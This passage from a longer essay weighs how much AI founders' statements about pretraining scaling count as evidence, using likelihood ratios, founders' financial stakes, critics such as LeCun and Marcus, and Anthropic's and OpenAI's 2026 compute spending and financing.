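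The result may be hard to interpret because both companies now want to control the pace of development. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits tied to loss. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the curves flatten in 2027, the cause may be a deliberate slowdown rather than a shortage of ideas.

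## What a founder's conviction is worth as evidence

Until OpenAI and Anthropic published their losses in late 2026, outsiders had to rely largely on founders' statements to judge whether pretraining was still yielding gains. Even an honest and well-informed founder's statement may be weak evidence, if he would have said the same thing whatever the results were.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should change nobody's mind. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the evidence supports the claim.

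Let the claim be that scaling works, meaning here that the next tenfold increase in training compute will lower the loss about as much as the published laws predict. A listener starts undecided, at 50 percent, and hears a founder praise scale at a conference. The founder sells large models, so he would probably say this anyway. Suppose the chance of the praise is 0.95 if scaling works and 0.85 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.12, and the listener's new estimate is

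0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

Now suppose the founder instead publishes a precise forecast of a large run's loss before training starts, and it comes true. If scaling works, a forecast that narrow might succeed 60 percent of the time, since a run can go wrong for other reasons. If scaling doesn't work, only luck would save it, perhaps 5 percent of the time. The ratio is 12:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

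All these numbers are invented. The same numbers also give the effect of the opposite outcomes:

| What the listener observes | Chance if scaling works | Chance if it doesn't | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder praises scale | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Founder doesn't praise it | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Precise forecast comes true | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| Precise forecast fails | 0.40 | 0.95 | 30% |

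If a founder nearly always praises scale, his praise raises his audience's confidence by 3 points, and its absence lowers that confidence by 25. The table also suggests why a founder might prefer praise to forecasts, since a failed forecast would remove much of his audience's confidence.

A listener who doesn't start at 50 percent can multiply their starting odds by the ratio. A sceptic who gives scaling a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. The successful forecast raises them to 12 to 9, or 57 percent, while the praise raises the sceptic's estimate only to 11 percent.

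Each additional founder who praises scale adds less evidence than the last, because founders read the same published graphs, talk to the same investors and hear one another's interviews. The tenth endorsement tells a listener almost nothing new. If the ten endorsements were independent, their likelihood ratios of 1.12 would multiply to about 3 and move an undecided listener from 50 to 75 percent.

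### Money, motive and survivors

Founders have reasons to praise scale whether or not it works. OpenAI has been raising billions of dollars to build its computing power ahead of a possible trillion-dollar stock listing, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). An OpenAI leader who said more computing power had stopped helping would be telling investors they had no reason to pay for it.

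A founder's personal wealth can depend on the answer too. Greg Brockman disclosed in court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). The company was then worth $852 billion, and a 10 percent fall in its value would have cost him about $3 billion on paper. Elon Musk's lawyer also read out a line from Brockman's 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). According to the reporter Rocket Drew, the lawyer kept returning to the stake to suggest that greed had driven Brockman.

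A hostile lawyer picked those lines, and Brockman could want a billion dollars and still be right about neural networks. But the journal shows that he was already thinking about both big machines and money in 2017, which makes it harder to argue that his enthusiasm for the machines came before his financial interest. Sam Altman, by contrast, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and has since acknowledged a small indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator. But his reputation is tied to scale, which can give him as strong a reason to defend scaling as money would.

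Motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, can mislead even a founder who is trying to be honest. Suppose one large run does better than expected and another does worse, each because of a programming error. Engineers search the disappointing run for mistakes, find the error and correct the result. They accept the good result without a similar search, so its error remains. After a few years of this, the company's records will overstate how well its methods work, even though every correction was legitimate.

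Survivorship affects which founders the public hears from. In a hypothetical group of 200 founders in 2016, half are convinced that enormous networks will win and half that small, clever ones will, but all of them are guessing. Enormous networks win, and a handful of the founders who backed them become rich. Each truthfully tells interviewers that they believed in scale from the beginning. Nobody interviews those who believed just as firmly but ran out of money or scaled up the wrong thing. If small networks had won, interviewers would have heard equally sincere stories from founders in the other half. A successful founder's memory of early conviction is therefore poor evidence that the conviction reflected insight.

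The same selection applies to one person's past predictions. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever expected fast computers to help solve robotics within three years, and also to bring general intelligence. A founder whose language model succeeded has little reason to mention the robotics prediction.

### What founders know that others don't

Founders also see results that nobody outside the company can see, including unpublished losses. This access makes their statements better evidence only if they would have said something else had the results been different. The evidence that they would is mixed. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still bringing gains, and Anthropic's figures later supported him, but Altman was most confident about unlimited spending during the flat period in OpenAI's own record.

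Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. At Stanford, in the same talk in which he defended scaling, Altman said that on very long tasks requiring good judgement, language models "seem much worse than people", as The Decoder reported. A company that sells language models gains little from that admission. A stronger example would be an OpenAI chief executive announcing that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that he would say this if it were true and a 2 percent chance if it were false. Both probabilities are low, but the first is ten times the second, so a listener who started at 50 percent should become 91 percent sure that the runs had stopped helping.

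### Sutskever's doubts

Sutskever was among the best-known advocates of scaling, so he may look like this kind of witness. But by the time he said that pretraining had plateaued, he had co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had far less computing power than its rivals. SSI had raised $3 billion in total by November 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, the interview in which Sutskever declared the age of scaling over, Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

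A company in that position needs investors and recruits to believe that ideas matter more than computing power. If its founder has a 70 percent chance of voicing doubts about scaling when the gains from it are running out, and a 50 percent chance when they aren't, hearing those doubts should raise an undecided listener's confidence that the gains are running out from 50 percent to only 58 percent. The same words from OpenAI's chief executive would have been much stronger evidence.

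Sutskever said that rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so their lead over SSI in research compute is smaller than their lead in total compute. He also argued that proving a new idea has seldom taken the largest machine available. For example, no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 GPUs. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design because people kept testing it with more compute, and asked how SSI, with 50 ideas and a smaller machine, would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed with Patel's account of the transformer's history. Microsoft AI's finding that many improvements shrink as compute grows is a further reason to take Patel's question seriously.

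He also has financial interests on both sides of the question. Reuters reports that he testified to owning about $5 billion of OpenAI in November 2025, the month of the Patel interview, and about $7 billion by the following May. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion, so an SSI stake of about 16 percent would have matched his OpenAI holding in 2025, but the size of his stake isn't public. One interview could hardly affect OpenAI's value, while SSI's ability to hire and raise money depended heavily on his case for research.

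People also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, so a founder's interest may have followed from his conviction. Trencseni (2025), in *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, finds that all three men are shaped by the positions they occupy. Sutskever, who runs a research company, thinks the main obstacle is that models generalise badly. Nadella, whose company Microsoft sells software to businesses, thinks the obstacle is how slowly businesses change the way they work. People do come to believe what suits their job, but someone who had privately lost faith in pure scaling by early 2024 might well have started a small research laboratory for that reason.

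Sutskever worked at OpenAI until May 2024, so he could have seen private evidence from the first year of its flat stretch. That advantage faded quickly. When he told Patel that Google seemed to have got more out of pretraining, and that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning, he attributed both points to what people were saying on Twitter. He did have private evidence about his own research, but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss.

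In July 2026 SSI announced a deal with Nvidia that would give it ten times as much compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). He had already told Patel that building the very best system takes much more compute, and that at first SSI needed only enough to prove its ideas, so the deal is less of a reversal than it looks. But a founder who had found that his ideas didn't work without a huge amount of compute would have signed the same deal.

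Nvidia says it invested after rare access to SSI's unpublished research. An investment of several billion dollars is stronger evidence than praise, but Nvidia also makes the chips SSI will use. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still reported only that a first product might be on its way.

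### LeCun and Marcus

Sceptics also have positions to defend. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former AI chief, considers language models a dead end. He wants systems that plan by using world models to predict the results of their actions. Brown University (2026) quotes him on the hundreds of billions invested in the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence: "It's complete BS." A few weeks before that report, his start-up, AMI, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

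LeCun would have said much the same without the money. Quartz notes that he had spent years arguing against the industry's favourite products before he raised it. He therefore didn't invent his doubts to sell shares, but repeating them adds no new evidence, because listeners could have predicted that he would. Altman said at Stanford that some critics tie their identity to a position and can't let go even when the data goes against them. That may be true of LeCun, and it could be equally true of Altman, who described scaling things up as the central lesson of his career.

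Investors can fund a company without sharing its founder's view, so a billion dollars doesn't establish Brown University's remark that investors seem to be coming around to LeCun's. David, the invented fund manager, would back an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success if the potential return were large enough. Nvidia has invested in both AMI and SSI while supplying chips to the companies that LeCun criticises, so its investments aren't evidence for any one side.

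Altman mentioned that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture that capable people had long failed to settle. That is better evidence than motive, and it refutes the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence could still be true, but it needs a date and a test to be worth much as a forecast.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later with a much lower loss than GPT-3.5. In April 2024 he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI's record partly supports him, because its pretraining loss had hardly moved since GPT-4, but Anthropic's was falling, and o1 appeared five months later. Marcus deserves less credit for the timing than someone who had announced a wall only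 in 2024, because a critic who keeps predicting a slowdown will eventually do so during one.

Marcus has also made a more useful statement, because it can be proved wrong. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

The founders could still be right despite these interests. To conclude from the interests that they are wrong would be the genetic fallacy, which is to judge a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea, which they call the context of discovery, from the grounds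 for accepting it, which they call the context of justification.

Altman's belief in scale may have begun as a taste for large things, but that would not make the loss curves better or worse evidence. The 2020 scaling law favored the big models that OpenAI's leaders already wanted, and a suspicious reader could have rejected it for that reason. The reader would have been right that the law was wrong about model size, but only by luck, because the error came from technical details of the experiments. The reader would also have rejected the finding that loss falls as compute increases, which held up.

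Because Brockman owns $30 billion of OpenAI, his saying that bigger models will help is weak evidence that they will. It would be a fallacy, though, to conclude from his stake that they won't. Once he produces measurements, outsiders can check those, and his stake matters only as a reason to check carefully.

The fallacy can also work in a person's favor. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, but that doesn't make his views on the next decade correct. He told Patel that he finds ideas by looking for "beauty, simplicity, elegance" and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. That may be an excellent way to find ideas, but someone still has to test them.

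Sutskever's case against relying on scale includes an argument that anyone can examine without trusting him. People need far less data than models do, which Amodei attributes to evolution. Sutskever accepts that explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, which machines could in principle copy.

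The argument has force, though mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity, that evolution had time to shape. Sutskever himself raised the possibility that human neurons do more computing than researchers think, in which case part of the brain's advantage would come from scale. SSI's valuation has no bearing on either objection.

### Signs that a leader follows evidence

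A leader's behavior is more useful to look at than their motives, which settle little. The most valuable habit is making dated, numerical forecasts, as OpenAI and Marin did for the loss of large training runs. Sutskever also gave Patel a numerical forecast, of 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person, but nobody could show it to be too optimistic before 2045.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's Pachocki made a much tighter prediction. The Information reported that he expected OpenAI to have systems able to do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,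 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and judged the result, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. The judgment looks generous, because a month later OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks lasting two to four hours. Saying that they "can carry out" tasks lasting several days therefore presumably means that they sometimes can. If OpenAI had a 95 percent chance of announcing success after really succeeding and a 50 percent chance after falling somewhat short, the announcement should raise an undecided listener's confidence that it succeeded from 50 to 66 percent. That is still better evidence than praise, but it only concerns whether OpenAI met its goal, which better algorithms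 could have achieved as easily as larger models.

Someone who cites a single forecast that came true may also be leaving out others that failed. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this by grading all its predictions. Of 69 since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. Its editors add that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. No founder's claims about scale come with a comparable table. Publishing one that included the misses would do more for a founder's credibility than writing another essay.

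It also helps if leaders say in advance what would make them give up. Sutskever told Patel that a "top-down belief" sustains a researcher when experiments contradict it, because the experiment may simply have a bug. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a researcher is 80 percent sure of an idea, and that experiments on a good idea fail half the time because of bugs, while experiments on a bad one fail 95 percent of the time. After one failure, the researcher should still be 68 percent sure and keep going. After five, the researcher should be only 14 percent sure, if the bugs are unrelated. Sutskever asked how a researcher knows when to stop debugging and abandon the direction, but he answered with the top-down belief again, which gives no stopping point. He was clearer about business. SSI plans to build superintelligence before selling anything, and he said it might drop that plan if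 progress takes too long or if the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI earlier.

Changing course after contrary findings is also a good sign, unless the change was convenient anyway. Altman said in 2026 that he had been wrong about AI's effect on white-collar jobs. He may have been following the evidence, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, points out that he and Amodei were softening their warnings as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, when alarming forecasts had become a liability. DeepMind's 2022 decision to publish evidence against its own largest model is more persuasive.

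## How belief in scale becomes spending, and how spending shapes the evidence

A founder whose forecasts are all correct still has to decide how much to spend. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the compute used to train it, but it doesn't include prices, customers or when those customers will pay. It therefore can't establish the last premise of the argument for building bigger, that the gain is worth its cost.

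A company could know exactly what loss a $10 billion training run will reach and still lose money on it. The finished model might bring in $6 billion a year until a rival's model displaces it three years after release. If customers adopt it at once, the company takes in $18 billion and ends up $8 billion ahead. If they need two years to change how they work, it takes in $6 billion and ends up $4 billion behind. The company might do better to wait a year if cheaper chips and better methods would cut the price of the same run to $4 billion, though a competitor may not wait. A firm with large profits elsewhere can survive a $4 billion shortfall, but a start-up may not.

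### Amodei's arithmetic

In February 2026 Amodei guessed that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. Patel asked why someone who believed that wouldn't buy the biggest data center he could get. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but much less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. It might take one or two years, or possibly five. A company has to order data centers a year or two ahead, so it commits the money before it knows when the revenue will come.

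He gave figures. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales, extended over a year) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Suppose Anthropic had trusted that trend and ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to start then:

| Growth in revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Yearly gap to the bill |
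|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| 8.9-fold a year | $89 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that Anthropic would go bankrupt in any of the last three cases, even the second, in which it would have grown almost ninefold two years in a row.

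In the fivefold case, revenue would catch up with the bill about ten months late. By then Anthropic would be roughly $400 billion short, even if it had spent all its revenue on compute. It could survive only if somebody lent it the difference, and a loss curve doesn't show whether anybody would.

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of the industry. A company buys $100 billion of compute a year. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to research, and the profit is $50 billion. Because the company buys the total in advance, demand decides how much is left for research. Keeping his ratio of three dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute that serves customers gives two further cases:

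| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

In this model, a company makes a large profit if it buys too little compute and a loss if it buys too much. The most profitable company has the least compute left to train its next model, so a single year's profit is a poor measure of whether spending on scale earns a return.

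Patel asked why a company that expects rapid progress wouldn't put more than half of its compute into research. Amodei replied that the returns are logarithmic. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion buys 1.4 times as much compute. If all of that compute went into pretraining, the 2020 law would predict a loss only 1.7 percent lower. The extra $20 billion could instead buy compute to serve customers who pay $60 billion, if there are enough of them. Whether the lower loss is worth giving up that revenue is a judgment that the scaling law can't settle.

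How much compute to buy depends partly on rivals. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion would. The loss would be about 6 percent lower under the 2020 law. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion, which is close to Musk's argument in the early funding talks. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. They disagreed about how much to buy, though neither questioned the scaling laws.

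### OpenAI's larger bet

Amodei complained that some other companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were doing things because they sounded cool. He didn't name them, but OpenAI had made the largest promises. In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, up to 70 times the annualized revenue of more than $20 billion that he expected by the end of that year. He has also said he wants OpenAI to have 250 gigawatts of data centers by 2033, at a cost he put at around $10 trillion, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. For comparison, New York City uses 5.5 gigawatts on average.

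Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, as To Vima's *Musk Sought $80B for Mars, OpenAI Trial Hears* (2026) reported. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), so it planned to spend about twice what it was then earning. Anthropic's best-known plan at the time, announced in November 2025, was also for $50 billion, but that was the plan's total investment in American data centers, not one year's spending.

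OpenAI's leaders may have forecast more demand than Amodei did, been more willing to risk the company, found it easier to raise money, or simply liked large projects. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, repeats Hao's report that Altman at times called Microsoft's chief executive daily to beg for more computing power. Those calls fit a preference for scale, but also a shortage of chips. We can't tell from the size of the order which of these explanations apply, just as David's data center was no evidence that he believed in scale.

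OpenAI also adjusted its plans. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. This is a more modest plan than the $1.4 trillion one, though it covers a shorter period.

### Where Anthropic's caution gave way

Buying too little computing capacity also causes problems. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked capacity. By May its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, more than five times the roughly $9 billion of five months earlier.

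Between May and October, Anthropic then signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It also arranged to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease data centers that partners will run for it. Published totals differ because they include different things. In October, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. An amended filing of 10 November put all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

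The late purchases were expensive. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put that quarter's short-term compute, which costs more than long-term capacity, at $5.0 billion. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from a little over $2 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third, when revenue was about $17 billion.

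Whether Amodei has abandoned his caution depends on whether one looks at the total commitment or the annual payments. The total of $900.9 billion is about 13 times the third quarter's annualized revenue of roughly $68 billion, which looks like the kind of promise he had criticized. But the payments run until 2045. According to the filing, $70.7 billion falls in the twelve months after September 2026, about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A further $381 billion falls between then and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Anthropic could cover that with less than twice its third-quarter revenue rate, although it has other bills to pay. These payments are far below the $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027 that Amodei had ruled out.

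Amodei may still be following the same rule. In December 2025 he said that Anthropic plans for a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which growth should fall below only about one time in ten. When revenue rises several-fold in a few months, the low case rises too, and the same rule allows a much bigger order. He had also hinted at large purchases in the February interview. When Patel supposed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, Amodei called numbers of that kind too small. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, gives Anthropic's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028.

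The risk is still real. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice, and in June customers were contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Sales more than doubled between the first and second quarters but rose by less than half in the third. Anthropic has kept some ways to exit its commitments. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of arrangements that allow termination or depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, and the SpaceX agreements will allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice.

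Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but You finds that its compute spending is growing faster, fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's revenue explains why its plans grew so much far better than scaling laws do, since nobody published a new one in 2026 that would account for the growth.

### How a promise becomes chips

Founders who believe in scale can order machines they can't yet pay for. Epoch AI traced how Anthropic financed a buildout it announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Anthropic promised to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years. A company set up for the purpose borrows against that promise, buys the equipment and hands it over as it arrives, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Investors committed $34.5 billion this way, and similar loans for the buildings brought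 the debt to nearly $50 billion.

Most of the lenders were also relying on Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use and agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without protection. The 2.75-point gap roughly measures their doubt about Anthropic, though it also reflects that the unprotected lenders are repaid last. The lenders didn't have to believe the scaling hypothesis, only that Anthropic would pay its rent for five years or that Broadcom would step in if it didn't.

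By August, Epoch AI thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Two months later, *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described sharply rising fear among lenders. Shareholders were more willing to provide money, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing to date, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the analyst Dylan Patel estimated that the two companies were taking about a third of all new AI compute.

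### Hao's argument that the bet fulfilled itself

Because these companies hold so much of the world's compute, they also decide which experiments get done. Every scaling law comes from training runs that someone paid for, and nobody has measured comparable curves for methods that didn't attract funding.

Hao, who interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for the book, argues that scale was a choice. Brodsky reports Hao's view that OpenAI's leaders shared a belief system and that their devotion to scale was more than a technical conclusion. In this account, Altman saw exponential growth as the fastest route to dominance. Spending based on this belief then helped produce evidence for it. OpenAI put its money into size, and ChatGPT succeeded. Google declared a "code red" and Meta turned to AI products. As more money and researchers went to large models, the number of impressive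 large models grew, while people working on small, carefully chosen datasets got little attention. As a result, the evidence an outsider sees about what works comes mostly from the approaches the industry funded.

The history supports part of this. By Gwern's account, richer laboratories declined the bet that OpenAI took, so other choices were clearly possible. Hao's examples of neglected alternatives are less convincing. One is BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained on documented public sources. It was carefully made, but it had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and only about two training tokens per parameter. Another is DeepSpeech, which Mozilla trained on recordings that volunteers donated. It was an open version of a Baidu design, and Baidu's researchers had found that speech recognition errors fall as a power law with more data.

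AlphaFold is a better example. DeepMind trained it on a fairly modest number of chips to predict the shapes of proteins, and its developers won a Nobel Prize. It shows that some very valuable problems can be solved without an enormous general model. But AlphaFold can't write a program or summarize a contract, so its success doesn't show that there was a cheaper way to build a system that can.

Hao also told Scientific American that the quest for general intelligence is "a faith-based idea" and not a scientific one. That is a fair description of what some people at OpenAI believed in 2017, but it doesn't apply to the loss curves, which nobody has to take on faith. Hao's critics and admirers can both miss this difference. Deck, for instance, writes that under scaling laws, performance improves in proportion to data, compute and parameters. That would be a far larger gain than under a law where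 ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent.

### Hooker's lottery

In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals, so a good method can lose without anyone intending it. Neural networks were once such a method. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s but lacked suitable machines until they borrowed graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another team trained a network of about the same size on three machines with four graphics chips each.

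Because of the hardware lottery, a good method can look bad when companies compare training costs. A hypothetical method might need half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same loss, but run at a tenth of the speed because today's chips are built for the large matrix multiplications that transformers use. It would cost about five times as much to train. A company would be right to reject it this year, and chip makers would then have no reason to build anything that suits it.

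A lack of money can also end the measurements too early. Here are two invented methods, with the loss that each still has above the floor:

| Compute | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

If the people working on method B can afford only 10 units, they will publish two results that are worse than A's, and probably lose their funding. Something like this is nearly always possible, because the transformer's own advantage over older networks grew with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found. But most methods that look worse at a small scale are also worse at a large one, and a company can't pay to test them all.

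Hooker went further in a 2025 essay, "On the Slow Death of Scaling", which argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that faith in scale has concentrated research in a few rich companies and pushed universities to the margins. Hooker has often pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi released seven months earlier. Falcon had more than 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with about 7 × 10²³ for the small Llama.

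A fivefold saving in seven months is still impressive, and it supports Hooker's claim that compute alone is a poor predictor across different methods, but it doesn't show that either developer would have done as well with less compute and the same method. OpenAI's loss also began to fall steeply only a few months after the essay. If that came mainly from better methods, Hooker was largely right, but if it came mainly from larger runs, the essay declared the death of scaling too early. Hooker also has an interest in the question, having co-founded Adaption Labs, a start-up whose success depends on systems that adapt efficiently after training.

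### "Bigger is better" as a habit of research

In "Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI" (2024), Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker dispute the assumptions that AI improves mainly through scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They argue that on many practical tasks, such as outlining organs in medical images, the gains from size taper off early. Meanwhile, compute requirements grow faster than performance, which increases spending, energy use and pollution. If research prestige goes to whoever has the largest model, people will pick problems where size helps and neglect others, for instance in health or education.

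Most of this argument concerns value, which scaling laws don't measure. A hospital that needs one kind of scan read correctly gains nothing from a lower loss on web text. But their first claim is too strong for general-purpose language models, where years of measurements show that more compute lowers the loss when the method stays the same. Paying customers are also some evidence of value. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to use. Those businesses could have chosen smaller, cheaper models, but evidently thought the large ones were worth the price for their work. Their choices don't account for the pollution, which harms other people.

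### What money can't do

The best reply to the self-fulfilment argument is that paying for a larger training run does not guarantee that the model will predict unseen text better. If belief in scale were self-fulfilling, OpenAI would have had better results. It had more money and conviction in 2024 than ever before, but its pretraining loss hardly moved, and GPT-4.5, an expensive bet on scale, disappointed.

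People with no stake in OpenAI have also found the same regularities. Bell Labs and Baidu fitted learning curves before anyone was spending billions on language models. DeepMind, a competitor, found that OpenAI's advice about model size was wrong but confirmed that more compute lowers the loss. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's original result and its errors, and Marin publicly forecast its own models' losses.

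Nearly all of the recent reproductions used transformers, so they don't address one part of the criticism. They show that the transformer's curve is real, but they can't show that another method would have had a worse one with the same money and a decade of research.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to supply the missing counterexample. It had reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.79 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. After it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many investors had concluded that good AI would need far fewer chips.

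V3 was certainly efficient. By the usual estimate it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and DeepSeek reported better scores than Llama's on most tests. The saving came partly from using only a small part of the network for each token. But the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek itself wrote, and the company had been scaling up all along:

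| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM (late 2023) | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ |
| V2 (May 2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In about a year, DeepSeek increased its models' parameters tenfold, their training text sevenfold and their training compute fourfold. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the American ban on exporting advanced chips. So even an unusually thrifty developer wanted more compute. DeepSeek's results are good evidence that its competitors overpaid for what they got, but not that they were wrong to want bigger runs.

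The investors' inference was also wrong. If a better method makes each dollar of compute more productive, a company may buy more compute. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that, in early 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital investment that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion.
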